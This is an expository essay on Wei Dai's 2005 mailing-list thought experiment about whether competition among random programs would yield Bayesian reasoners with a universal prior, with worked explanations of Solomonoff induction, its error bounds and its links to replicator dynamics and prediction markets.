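# Would evolution among random programs produce Bayesian reasoners with a universal prior?

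## The thought experiment and the argument it contains

A Bayesian reasoner learns from evidence by giving each hypothesis a probability and revising those probabilities as observations come in. The probabilities it holds before seeing the evidence in question are its prior. Statisticians and epistemologists have long disagreed about where a prior should come from. One proposed answer is the universal distribution, which gives each hypothesis a computer program can express a weight of about 2^-n, where n is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it. Simpler hypotheses therefore start with more weight.

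In the summer of 2005, the cryptographer Wei Dai imagined a great many robots that run random programs and compete for limited resources (Dai 2005, *Re: what relation do mathematical models have with reality?*). He expected the survivors to approximate Bayesian reasoners and their priors to be mostly the universal distribution. If he was right, a population with no initial beliefs and no designer would acquire the prior that Bayesian learning seems to require.

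### Priors, Bayes' rule and programs

To update by Bayes' rule, a reasoner multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the products to add up to one. For example, Anna has a coin that is either fair or two-headed, and she starts with a probability of 0.9 that it is fair and 0.1 that it is two-headed. The coin lands heads three times. This has a probability of 1/8 if the coin is fair and 1 if it is two-headed, so the products are 0.1125 and 0.1. After rescaling, Anna's probability that the coin is two-headed is about 47%. After ten heads in a row, it is more than 99%.

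Ben trusts coins more and starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance that this one has two heads. Ten heads raise that only to about 51%, though a few more will bring him close to Anna's estimate. Carla starts at zero and stays there however many heads she sees, because zero times anything is zero. So someone with a badly wrong prior can still recover, though it takes longer, as long as the prior gives the truth some probability.

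It is harder to choose between the hypothesis that the coin has two heads and the hypothesis that a hidden mechanism will produce a hundred heads and then a tail. Both gave ten heads a probability of 1, so Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged. Until the hundred-and-first toss, only the prior can favour one over the other.

The thought experiment also uses two ideas from computing, random programs and computable environments. A program here is a finite string of bits that a fixed general-purpose computer can run, and a random program is one whose bits are each chosen by flipping a fair coin. Nearly all such programs do nothing interesting. A computable environment is a world whose observations, or the probabilities of those observations, some program could generate. Examples are a light that blinks every third second and a die loaded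 to show six half the time. No one in the environment needs to know the program. In *Re: decision theory papers*, posted to the mailing list where the 2005 exchange took place, Dai (2002) quoted the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, whose theory of rational decision assumes only that the environment comes from a computable but unknown probability distribution.

### The exchange on the Everything List

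Dai announced that mailing list, the Everything List, in January 1998, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. Its members discussed the idea that all possible universes exist, and several used the universal distribution to say how much weight each universe should carry. Dai had doubts about it. The discussion that led to the robots began on 13 July 2005 with a story Dai told in *is induction unformalizable?* (2005). Aliens offer to sell Earth black boxes that solve the halting problem. Each box can tell whether any given program will ever stop running, which no program can do for all programs. The sample box passes every test, and people want to buy. But the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from fraud is in Carla's position. It reasons with the universal distribution, which gives probability zero to anything uncomputable, so it must attribute the whole run of correct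 answers to chance.

One reader objected that the machine could at least believe in a box that works for programs up to some size S. Dai replied that the machine would give this a probability of only about 2^-S. He added that no matter how large a size tests had already confirmed, the machine would still give the box only a 2^-100 probability of handling programs 100 bits longer. He took the story to show that the universal distribution misses part of what people ordinarily mean by learning from experience.

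By 22 July the discussion had turned to how mathematics relates to reality. Brent Meeker, another member, held that people build models from their experience and judge them chiefly by how accurately they predict. He counted mathematics among these models and called arithmetic "just the physics of counting". On 24 July Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, answered that predictive accuracy is not enough to choose between models. Finney argued that infinitely many models fit any finite body of evidence, and that noise in the evidence makes the choice harder, so choosing one model over another takes assumptions that do not come from the evidence. He named the universal prior as one candidate without insisting on it, but held that a reasoner needs some prior. From this he inferred that mathematics and logic must in some sense come before reality, since without them nobody could hold prior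 beliefs about models.

Meeker answered that the problem hardly arises in practice, in a message that Finney (2005) forwarded to the list the same day under the subject line Dai later replied to. Scientists want a new theory to cohere with the theories they already have, and under that constraint they may struggle to find even one candidate. Meeker thought the process starts from an intuitive physics, including mathematics and logic, that evolution has hardwired into human beings. He recommended William Cooper's book *The Evolution of Reason: Logic as a Branch of Biology*. In its opening chapter, "The Biology of Logic", Cooper (2001) likens the usual picture of reason and evolution to Ptolemy's astronomy, with the earth at its centre. Meeker regarded logic as a set of consistency conditions that keep people from talking nonsense. He added that even those conditions have changed, since not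 long ago people would have called quantum mechanics and relativity contrary to logic.

Finney accepted the biology but thought it moved the puzzle back a few billion years. In his post of 25 July he first dealt with the supposed shortage of theories. There are always infinitely many, including the theory that the data are pure noise and look lawful by coincidence. People have trouble finding new ones because they look for short ones, which means they have already adopted something like the universal distribution. He then turned to evolution, treating the line from the first replicator on earth to human beings as one long learning process in which life acquired its intuitive physics. He asked whether that learning was Bayesian and, if so, what the priors were. "Can a string of RNA have priors?" he wrote. He also framed the question in terms of design, asking for the minimum of mathematics,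 logic and prior expectation that someone would have to put into a perfect learning machine. Life had evidently produced a very good learner, yet it seemed to him that this ought to be impossible, "because there is no foundation". He ended by admitting that he was pretty confused.

Meeker replied within about an hour that one could model an RNA string that arises naturally in some environment as expressing a prior about how probable such strings are there. He said the learning machine would need to be able to reproduce, and to be in an environment where it competed with other reproducing learners. He also asked why elementary particles and entropy gradients were not a sufficient foundation. In this reply, Meeker already substituted competition among learners for built-in beliefs, but he did not say what the winners would believe.

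In a reply dated 31 July 2005, Dai answered the question about RNA by saying that biological evolution bears little resemblance to Bayesian learning, because Bayesian learning assumes logical omniscience and evolution has little ability to make logical deductions. Logical omniscience is knowledge of everything that follows from what one believes. Bayes' rule requires it at every step, since the reasoner has to know how probable the latest observation is under each hypothesis, and working that out may take a long deduction. For example, if one hypothesis is that a signal spells out the digits of pi from the millionth place onward, nobody can raise or lower its probability without first calculating those digits.

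To the question about the learning machine he answered with the robots.

### The argument in steps

Dai describes "large numbers of robots with much computational power, but random programs", and sets them to compete for limited resources in a computable environment. What follows from this takes him three sentences. Set out with its unstated joints, the argument runs like this:

1. Among enough random programs, some will make a robot behave approximately as a Bayesian reasoner.
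2. Competition eliminates the rest, and it leaves those reasoners whose priors give the actual environment a significant probability.
3. The universal distribution is the simplest prior that gives the actual environment a significant probability, so the survivors' priors will mostly be the universal distribution.
4. Nobody gave the robots any beliefs to start from, so a foundation for learning has come out of none.

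The first step relies partly on counting. A particular program of n bits turns up about once in 2^n random draws, so a large enough crowd of robots will contain it. But a program of 300 bits, which is less than forty characters of ordinary text, appears only about once in 10^90 draws, and the observable universe holds roughly 10^80 atoms. Many different programs might do the job equally well, which would make success more likely, but Dai gives no estimate and asks only that the initial number be "sufficiently large". The argument holds as a claim about what is possible in principle, but it does not describe anything that could take place.

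The second step depends on the phrase "significant probability", and the coin example shows what it might mean. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the two-headed coin, so a robot that starts at a million to one against the truth needs about twenty tosses to reach even odds. If its rivals reach even odds in three tosses and take the resources, the robot may not survive for twenty. A robot in Carla's position never reaches even odds. The second step also depends on the stipulation that the environment is computable. If Dai had put his robots in a world that contained a genuine halting box, a robot with the universal distribution would have been the one that could not learn, as his story of 13 July implies.

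The third step is the boldest, and it involves simplicity in two ways that are easy to confuse. The universal distribution favours simple hypotheses about the world, but Dai expects robots to have it because it is itself simple *as a prior*. He does not explain why that should matter. The likeliest reason is that coin flips generate the programs, so a program ten bits shorter than another turns up 1,024 times as often. If two priors work equally well for a robot, the one that takes fewer bits to write down should therefore be far more common among the survivors. This assumes that the universal distribution takes fewer bits than any other prior that would keep a robot alive, which Dai asserts without argument. His claim that the priors "will mostly be UDist", his abbreviation for the universal distribution, is also ambiguous. It may mean that most of the surviving robots have that prior, or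 that each survivor's prior consists mostly of it, with some peculiarities mixed in.

The conclusion directly answers Finney's question about the least a designer would have to give a learner. On Dai's account, the designer supplies no mathematics, logic or expectations, and so has "created foundation out of none". That is true of the individual robot's beliefs, but the designer does supply powerful computers, a language for their programs, a way of drawing programs at random, a contest, and a world that some program could generate.

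### What the sketch leaves open

Dai presented the thought experiment and its argument in a mailing-list post. He described the robots in two paragraphs and gave no proof, calculation or simulation. He used the verb "expect" throughout, and left out several details that a proof would have to specify.

He does not say what makes a program random. The natural reading is that fair coin flips generate each program in a fixed language, but the choice of language affects which programs are short, and hence common. He also does not give the rule of competition. A contest that rewards accurate forecasts selects for different traits than one in which robots may also smash one another. Nor does he specify the number of robots or the length of the contest, although a short contest may end before slow learners catch up.

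Dai's robots also do not reproduce or mutate, as far as he tells us, whereas Meeker had made reproduction a condition. The contest only removes robots, so whatever the last survivors can do, some robot could do at the outset. This helps explain an apparent inconsistency in the post. Dai denies that biological evolution resembles Bayesian learning, but a few lines later he writes that actual evolution "can be seen as a more efficient version" of his experiment. The two remarks are consistent if he is denying a resemblance in the process but comparing what it produces, since a process that deduces nothing could still produce creatures that reason. Evolution could also do so in far fewer than 10^90 attempts if it keeps partial successes and varies them, whereas in Dai's experiment a complete reasoner has to appear in a single draw. This is a reconstruction, since Dai does not say where the greater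 efficiency comes from.

In a postscript, Dai supposes that one of the surviving robots takes an interest in philosophy. It might notice that it learns much as a Bayesian reasoner with the universal distribution would, and to justify itself it might invent a philosophy like that of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who treats the universe as the output of a program. Dai wonders whether the same thing has happened "in our own case as well".

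## The universal distribution

Dai's argument requires a prior that gives every computable environment some probability and lets a reasoner find the right one without taking too long. Two theorems, both with short proofs, show how far the universal distribution meets these requirements.

### Programs written by coin flips

The definition starts with a universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other computer given a description of it. A laptop with unlimited memory would be one. The version theorists use here reads its program from an input tape, one bit at a time, without going back. It computes on a second tape and prints 0s and 1s on a third, where it cannot erase them.

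Suppose a fair coin decides every bit on the input tape. The universal distribution gives a string x, such as 01101, the probability that the machine's output will begin with x. The usual symbol for this is M(x). A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^-n, so

M(x) = the sum of 2^-length(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The programs in this sum must be self-delimiting, which means that the machine can tell where a program ends from the bits it has already read, so no program is the beginning of another. The formula counts a program once, when the machine has read just enough to print x, and ignores its longer continuations. Without such a rule the sum could grow without limit. The 2^n strings of n bits each have weight 2^-n, so every length could add as much as 1 to the total, and there are infinitely many lengths. *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and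 Universal Probability* (2012) makes the same contrast for programs that halt, whose weights add up to at most 1 if they are self-delimiting and to infinity on a universal machine without that restriction.

A reasoner that has seen x gives probability M(x1)/M(x) to a 1 coming next, where x1 is x followed by a 1. The probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to slightly less than 1, because some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more. Ray Solomonoff, who invented the distribution, rescaled the two probabilities so that they add up to 1.

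Short programs contribute most of the sum. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a few instructions can print it. Most strings of a million bits have no description much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2^(n-10) programs shorter than n-10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of n bits can have a program that saves more than ten bits. The complexity of a hypothesis is the length of the shortest program that calculates the probabilities it gives to observations.

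### A lamp and four programs

The real sum runs over infinitely many programs, but a toy machine with four programs shows how it works. Anna checks a lamp once a minute and records whether it is on or off. Each program describes one way the lamp might behave.

| Program | Lamp | Starting weight | After "on" | After "on, on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | always on | 1/8 | 4/7 | 4/5 |
| 001 | always off | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
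| 0100 | on, off, repeating | 1/16 | 2/7 | 0 |
| 01010 | on, on, off, off, repeating | 1/32 | 1/7 | 1/5 |

The four weights add up to 11/32. The other 21/32 is the probability that the coin flips do not form a program on this machine, so Anna leaves it out when she rescales.

At the first check the lamp is on. That eliminates the program for a lamp that is always off and leaves weights of 4/32, 2/32 and 1/32, which rescale to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Two of the remaining programs have the lamp on at the second check, so Anna's probability for "on" is 5/7, or about 71%. If it is on again, the alternating program is eliminated too, and her probability for a third "on" rises to 80%. If the lamp is off at the third check, only the five-bit program is left, and she is certain of everything that follows.

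Each program gives an observation a probability of either 1 or 0, so Bayes' rule only deletes the programs that gave it 0 and rescales the rest. After two checks, Anna still favours "always on" over the five-bit program by four to one.

### A prior over probabilistic hypotheses

Many environments are not this orderly. A loaded die follows a rule that a program can encode, but the rule gives only probabilities. The coin flips on the input tape can supply both the rule and the random outcomes. Suppose a program of c bits makes the machine copy the rest of its input to the output. For any string x of n bits, the machine will then print x if the next n flips match it. The copying program therefore adds 2^-c times 2^-n to M(x). The first factor is a prior weight for the hypothesis that the observations are fair coin flips, and the second is the probability that fair flips would produce x.

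The same split works for every hypothesis. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, use it to prove that M is a Bayesian mixture, a weighted average of the probabilities that different hypotheses give to the data. On the kind of universal machine they consider, any program that produces output has two parts. One is a code for some particular machine, and the other is the input for that machine. Grouping the programs by their codes gives

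M(x) = the sum over all machines i of 2^-c(i) × P_i(x),

where c(i) is the length of the code for machine i, and P_i(x) is the probability that machine i, fed with coin flips, prints something beginning with x. Every computable probability distribution over sequences is the P_i of some machine, so every computable hypothesis is in the sum with a weight above zero. The list also contains machines that sometimes stop printing, which do no harm.

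Textbooks often write the weights as 2^-K, where K is the complexity of the hypothesis. This changes M(x) by no more than a constant factor, as mathematicians have known since 1970. Wood and his colleagues added that the two constructions yield exactly the same set of distributions, except on the empty string. Every M is a mixture of this kind, and every such mixture is the M of some universal machine.

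The universal distribution trades simplicity against fit. The essay *Occam's Razor* considers a coin that has come up HTTHHT. The hypothesis that someone fixed the coin to show exactly this sequence fits 64 times better than the hypothesis that the coin is fair. But a program for the fixed sequence has to store the six outcomes, and those six extra bits divide its weight by 64, cancelling the better fit. In the sequence HTHHTHHHTHHHHTHHHHHT, each run of heads is one longer than the last. A fair coin gives these twenty flips a probability of about one in a million. If a program for the pattern takes, say, twelve more bits than the fair-coin program, the distribution already favors the pattern by 2^8, or 256 to one.

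Statisticians' standard priors can give simple hypotheses little or no weight. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) considers the hypothesis that all ravens are black. Suppose Ben treats each raven as an independent draw and starts by considering every fraction of black ravens equally likely. A fraction of exactly 100% then has a probability of zero, which puts him in the same position as Carla with the coin. Even if there are only a billion ravens, after seeing a million, all of them black, he is just 0.1% confident that the rest are black too. The universal distribution gives "always black" substantial weight from the start, because a very short program can print the same symbol endlessly, and that weight grows as he sees more black ravens.

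### The price of learning

Both theorems depend on a property that theorists call dominance. For any hypothesis P_j in the mixture, and for any string x whatever,

M(x) ≥ 2^-c(j) × P_j(x).

The bound holds because M(x) is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them. Up to a constant factor, the complexity K of the hypothesis can replace c(j). If the true hypothesis has a complexity of 20 bits, M assigns the data at least about a millionth of the probability that the true hypothesis assigns them, even after a billion observations.

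Suppose first that the environment is deterministic, like the lamp, and that its complexity is K. We can score a forecaster by log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, 1/2 a loss of one bit, 1/1024 a loss of ten bits, and zero an infinite loss. The probabilities that M gives to the successive observations multiply to M(x), so the losses add up to minus the logarithm of M(x). By dominance, M(x) is at least about 2^-K. A reasoner who predicts with M therefore loses at most about K bits in total, however long the sequence is. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* states the same bound in natural logarithms, as K times ln 2.

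The lamp example confirms this calculation. If the five-bit program is the true one, Anna gave the first three observations probabilities of 7/11, 5/7 and 1/5. Their product is 1/11, so she loses about 3.5 bits on those observations and nothing afterwards. If she had not rescaled, she would have lost exactly five bits.

The bound also limits the number of mistakes. When there are only two possible symbols and a reasoner bets on the likelier one, it is wrong only if it gave the actual symbol a probability of at most 1/2. Each mistake therefore adds at least one bit to its loss, so it can make at most about K mistakes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a different method to derive a slightly looser limit of about 1.4 mistakes for each bit of a program that generates the sequence.

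K can greatly overestimate the number of mistakes still to come. In one of Hutter's examples, every observation is the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe, so the bound on total errors allows a million. But the first observation contains the whole picture, and a second bound, on future errors, allows only a small fixed number after it.

In a probabilistic environment, even someone who knew the loaded die's true odds would keep losing bits at every throw, so it is more useful to compare the reasoner's probabilities with the true ones. For sequences of 0s and 1s, we can measure the error by squaring the difference between the two probabilities of a 0 at each step and adding up the squares over all steps. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected total is at most (ln 2 / 2) × K, or about 0.35K, plus a constant. Hutter (2003) calls this Solomonoff's central result in *On the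 Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*.

The proof again starts from dominance. The true distribution never gives a string more than about 2^K times the probability that M gives it, so the natural logarithm of that ratio is at most about K ln 2. The logarithm for a whole string is the sum of the logarithms for its separate predictions. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected logarithm at each step is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities. The total expected squared error is therefore at most about (K ln 2)/2.

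If the environment has a complexity of 100 bits, the total is about 35. Each error of more than ten percentage points adds more than 0.01 to this total, so a sequence of any length contains fewer than 3,500 such errors on average, leaving aside the constant. The reasoner's probabilities converge on the true ones with probability 1.

Neither theorem determines when the errors will occur. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that the probability M gives to the correct symbol in a computable sequence approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. Hutter attributes the delay to numbers with short descriptions. After n ones in a row, M gives a 0 a probability of roughly 2^-K(n), so it gives a 0 a higher probability after 2^20 ones than after some nearby number with no special structure. He compares this to the precautions people took against software failures on 1 January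 2000. In Dai's contest, a robot could keep its total losses within the bound and still lose a lot at a bad moment.

A different prior might do better in some environments, but no prior with a short description can do much better in any environment. Hutter shows that if a short program can calculate a prior, the weight that prior gives to an environment of complexity K can exceed 2^-K by only a bounded factor. For a 50-bit program, the factor is about 2^50, which would reduce log loss by at most about 50 bits. He adds that, by a counting argument, errors on the order of K are unavoidable for most environments.

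### Changing the machine

K and M both depend on the choice of universal machine, called the reference machine. A hypothesis that takes ten bits in one programming language may take two hundred in another. But any universal machine can simulate any other, so some fixed string of bits, in effect a compiler, lets machine A run programs written for machine B. If the compiler is c bits long, every program for B has a counterpart on A that is c bits longer. Moving from B to A therefore raises the complexity of any string by at most c bits and shrinks M(x) by a factor of at most 2^c. A compiler in the other direction limits how much complexity can fall and M(x) can grow, and these limits together are known as the invariance theorem.

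The compiler's length does not depend on x, so a reasoner who picks an awkward machine lowers the probability it assigns to x by at most a fixed factor. Its predictions still converge on the true probabilities in any computable environment. But the factor can be enormous, about 10^150 for a 500-bit compiler, and Hutter concedes that predictions from sequences shorter than a typical compiler can be arbitrary. How much the choice of language weakens Dai's claim about the simplest prior is a separate question.

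### Approximation from below

A computer can approximate M(x) but cannot calculate it exactly. It starts with an estimate of zero and runs all programs, giving each a little time in turn. Whenever a program prints something that begins with x, the computer adds that program's weight to the estimate. The estimate never goes down, and it eventually gets arbitrarily close to M(x). But nobody can tell how close it is at any point, because a short program that has printed nothing for a million years may still print x. Predictions are harder still to approximate, because they are ratios of two such estimates and can rise or fall as the computation continues.

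No program can calculate M's predictions, however clever its method. If one could, a slightly longer program could print, at each step, whichever symbol M made less likely. M would give each symbol in that sequence a probability of at most 1/2 and so lose at least one bit at every step, which would make its total loss infinite. But M's total loss must be finite on any sequence that a finite program prints, so no program can calculate its predictions.

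For any computable forecaster, the same trick gives a computable sequence on which it does no better than guessing. Hutter proves more generally that no computable distribution dominates all the computable ones. Dai's robots run programs, so they could at best approximate the universal distribution. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that the need to approximate undermines the usual reply about the choice of machine, because computable approximations that start from different machines do not always converge.

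### From Solomonoff to Schmidhuber

In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) looked for a general method for extrapolating a long sequence of symbols. He proposed four models. One of them assigned each sequence a prior probability based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print it. He offered few rigorous results and was not certain that all four models were equivalent. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he arrived at what is now called Kolmogorov complexity several years before anyone else, as a by-product of looking for a prior. Andrei Kolmogorov came to it later through information theory and the problem of randomness, and Gregory Chaitin was a third inventor.

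Leonid Levin fixed a flaw in Solomonoff's definition. Solomonoff had averaged over the computable probability distributions, but no program can list all of these without also listing others. In a 1970 paper with Alexander Zvonkin, Levin included every distribution that a program can approximate from below, even if its probabilities sum to less than 1. A program can list these distributions, and their mixture is one of them. Hutter later proved further bounds, including limits on how many more errors Solomonoff's method makes than a forecaster who knows the true distribution, and extended the theory from prediction to action.

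All the work above uses the distribution to describe what a reasoner should expect to observe, but Jürgen Schmidhuber applied it to what exists. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), he imagines a Great Programmer who runs every computable universe on one big computer. The first program gets every second step, the second gets every second remaining step, and so on, so the computer eventually reaches every moment of every computable universe. The inhabitants notice no delay because their clocks are part of the computation.

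Schmidhuber argues that it takes less information to run all these universes than to run just one. A program that runs a single history full of random events has to specify how each event turned out, and almost no histories have short descriptions. The program that runs everything needs none of those details and can be very short. Similarly, a few lines of code can print every possible book of a given length, but a program that prints only one of those books would usually have to be about as long as the book itself.

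He then asks whether a short program produces our universe. Many programs, most of them very long, have outputs that begin with our history so far. To choose among them he needs a prior over programs, and he calls the universal prior the "obvious candidate". It favours short programs, which suggests that the regularities people have seen will continue.

Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* generalises this by treating a theory of everything as a probability distribution over complete histories of the universe. If an observer knows only that their universe contains them, the probability that they are in a particular universe containing them is proportional to that universe's prior probability. By then Schmidhuber preferred a distribution called the "speed prior", which also gives lower probability to histories that take longer to compute. Under this prior, the probability that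 our universe will last 1,024 times as long as it has already lasted is at most 1 in 1,024.

Dai's philosophical robot starts only with a prior over its own observations. To reach Schmidhuber's position, it must also assume that universes come into existence in proportion to the same weights. Nothing in the contest selects for the truth of that assumption.

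## Selection on a population as Bayesian updating

The claim that competition produces Bayesian reasoning could mean either of two things. The first is that programs' shares of the population change the way a Bayesian's probabilities for hypotheses do. The second is that each surviving program holds probabilities of its own and updates them. Dai claimed the second. The first is easier to prove, and it can be true of a population whose members never learn anything. It also bears on Finney's question of whether evolution learned in a Bayesian way.

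### One equation, two readings

In 1877 Francis Galton showed the Royal Society a device that illustrated natural selection with beads. The beads in the top compartment represented the distribution of a trait among parents. As they fell into the middle compartment, a divider shaped to represent each variant's fitness moved some out of sight, and the bottom compartment displayed the survivors as a new generation. According to Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference*, statisticians have since rediscovered the device and use it to illustrate Bayes' theorem.

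The arithmetic is the same in both uses. Biologists call the simplest model of selection the replicator equation. It divides a population into types that copy themselves exactly, and the fitness of a type is the average number of copies each member leaves:

new share = old share × fitness / mean fitness.

Bayes' rule has the same form. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gave to the evidence:

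new probability = old probability × likelihood / probability of the evidence.

Even the denominators match. Mean fitness is the average of the fitnesses, weighted by the shares, and the probability of the evidence is the average of the likelihoods, weighted by the prior. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, and Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, noticed the match independently. Harper set it out as a dictionary:

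| In a population | In a reasoner |
|---|---|
| Share of a type | Prior probability of a hypothesis |
| Fitness | Likelihood |
| Mean fitness | Probability of the evidence |
| Share in the next generation | Probability after the evidence |

Suppose a fifth of the beetles in a wood are dark, and each dark beetle leaves three offspring while each light one leaves one. In the next generation, 3/7 of the beetles are dark. A reasoner who gives a hypothesis a probability of 1/5, then sees evidence three times as likely under it as under the only alternative, also updates to 3/7.

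### A contest between forecasters

The replicator equation applies whatever makes one type fitter than another. For a contest between forecasters, the simplest rule is proportional growth, where each round multiplies a program's resources by the probability it gave to what happened. A program keeps all its resources if it gave the outcome probability 1 and loses them all if it gave probability 0. If new supplies also double every program's resources each round, the doubling doesn't affect each program's share of the total.

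Two programs watch a sequence of 0s and 1s. Program A always assigns probability 0.5 to the next bit being 1, and starts with 1/2 of the resources. Program B always assigns it probability 0.9, and starts with 1/8. Other programs hold the rest, and we can ignore them here. Each 1 multiplies A's resources by 0.5 and B's by 0.9, so after n ones in a row the ratio of B's resources to A's is 0.25 × 1.8^n.

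| Ones so far | A's resources | B's resources | Ratio of B to A | Joint forecast of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.113 | 0.45 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.101 | 0.81 | 68% |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 0.091 | 1.46 | 74% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.044 | 89 | 90% |

B takes the lead at the third 1. If the next symbol were a 0, the ratio of B's resources to A's would be divided by five and A would lead again. In the long run, B gains on A only if more than about 73% of the symbols are 1s. The last column shows the average of the two programs' probabilities, weighted by their resources. It rises from 58% to almost 90%, matching the forecast of a Bayesian who started at four to one in favour of A. The rise comes entirely from the shift in resources, because A gives 50% and B gives 90% throughout.

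A betting market can produce proportional growth without a referee. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) studied bettors who use the Kelly rule, choosing each stake to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. They proved that the market price equals the wealth-weighted average of the bettors' probabilities. When the event occurs, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by the probability they gave it divided by the price, so wealth updates by Bayes' rule.

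If A and B hold 80% and 20% of the money, the price of a bet on a 1 is 0.58. Under the Kelly rule, B stakes 76% of its money on a 1 and A stakes 14% against it. When a 1 comes up, 11% of all the money passes from A to B. B then holds 31%, which is also the probability that Bayes' rule gives B.

Beygelzimer and her colleagues also simulated a market of 100 bettors who started with equal wealth. Each had a fixed belief about the probability of an event, chosen at random between 0 and 1. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, bettors whose beliefs were near 2/3 held most of the money. The distribution of wealth almost perfectly matched the beliefs of a Bayesian who had started with every frequency equally likely and seen the same 15 outcomes. The market price is the wealth-weighted average of the bettors' probabilities only when nobody holds unsettled bets. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian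 Model Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for markets with unsettled bets, in which the price also depends on the bets people already hold.

### The universal mixture without a reasoner

Now replace the two programs with an unlimited population of fixed forecasting programs whose bits come from coin flips. A particular program of c(i) bits then makes up 2^-c(i) of the population and starts with that share of the resources. Suppose the string x has appeared so far. Proportional growth has multiplied program i's resources by every probability it gave along the way, and these multiply to P_i(x), the probability it gives to the whole string. The resources of all the programs therefore add up to

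the sum over all programs i of 2^-c(i) × P_i(x).

This is the formula for M(x) as a mixture. The population's forecast of a 1 is the average of the probabilities its programs give to a 1 coming next, weighted by their resources. Each program's resources times its probability is 2^-c(i) × P_i(x1). These products add up to M(x1), and the total resources are M(x), so the forecast is M(x1)/M(x). A reasoner with the universal distribution would make the same forecast, but no program in the population has to weigh hypotheses against each other.

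The match is exact if the population includes every machine in Levin's mixture. Some of those machines never produce an exact probability in finite time, so a contest that requires a number each round would have to exclude them. The remaining mixture is slightly different, but it still gives positive weight to every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate.

An even cruder contest gives the universal distribution directly. Each robot runs a program generated by coin flips, prints guesses one symbol at a time, and is removed at its first mistake. By definition, M(x) is the probability that a random program's output begins with x, so after x has appeared, a fraction M(x) of the original robots remain. Of these, a fraction M(x1)/M(x) will guess 1 next. The robots need no sensors, because their guesses don't depend on what happens. Like Dai's contest, this one only removes robots,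 but there is no limit to how long its judge might have to wait for a slow robot to print.

The population's losses are also limited. Beygelzimer and her colleagues proved that a market's total log loss exceeds that of any one bettor by at most log(1/w), where w is the bettor's starting share of the money. The proof uses only the fact that nobody can own more than all the money. Whenever the market loses one bit more than a bettor, that bettor's share doubles, so a bettor who starts with 1/8 of the money can beat the market by at most three bits in total. This is the same dominance bound as before, with money in place of probability, and it holds for any sequence.

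A population can forecast well even when all its members are wrong. Shalizi considered a random sequence in which 1s come only in runs of even length, separated by runs of 0s of any length. Each of his hypotheses predicts the next symbol from a fixed number of recent symbols. None can be exactly right, because once a run of 1s fills a hypothesis's memory, the remembered symbols don't show whether the run's length so far is odd or even. As observations accumulate, probability shifts from every particular hypothesis to others with longer memories. With a suitable prior, the combined forecast still converges to the true probabilities, although it always gives some probability to a lone 1 between two 0s, which cannot occur. A population of all programs would include the correct rule, since a short program can keep track of odd and even.

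These results weaken Dai's objection that Bayesian learning, unlike evolution, requires logical omniscience. In a contest of forecasters, each program computes only its own forecast. The rules of growth then adjust each program's share of the population, so nobody needs to compare what different programs imply.

However, they do not establish his conclusion about priors. The weights of 2^-c(i) come from the coin flips, before any competition. Competition moves resources away from those weights and towards the programs that best forecast the actual environment, so after a long contest the shares look like the beliefs of someone who has already learned about that environment. A survivor picked at random may be a specialist with a description of the environment built in, and the derivation does not show that it has a universal prior of its own.

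### When growth is not evidence

Shalizi wrote that "Bayesian updating also follows the replicator equation" and called it an extra simple case. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, takes this to mean that a process can follow the equation without being Bayesian updating, since many things grow in proportion to their size without inferring anything. For example, if two savings accounts pay 2% and 5% interest, their shares of the total follow the replicator equation each year, but the interest rates are not probabilities of any evidence.

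Growth counts as evidence only if the growth rates can be read as likelihoods. Suppose robot X triples its resources on rainy days and doubles them on sunny days, while robot Y's resources stay the same in any weather. We may multiply every robot's growth on rainy days by one number and on sunny days by another, because that leaves their shares unchanged. If rain and sun are the only possibilities, each robot's two rescaled rates must add up to 1 to be likelihoods. But any rescaling that makes Y's rates add up to 1 makes X's add up to more than 2. X takes over because it grows faster than Y in both kinds of weather, whereas a forecaster who gives rain a higher probability than another forecaster does must give sun a lower one.

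*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) proved a general version of this for an agent that plans its move in a two-player game. If one strategy does at least as well as another against every move of the opponent, and better against some move, the standard payoffs cannot be log-likelihoods. When the agent has more strategies than the opponent has moves, the payoffs in almost every table cannot be log-likelihoods, whether or not one strategy dominates another. The rain example shows why, since with two kinds of weather and a thousand types of robot, a thousand pairs of growth rates would all have to satisfy the same equation.

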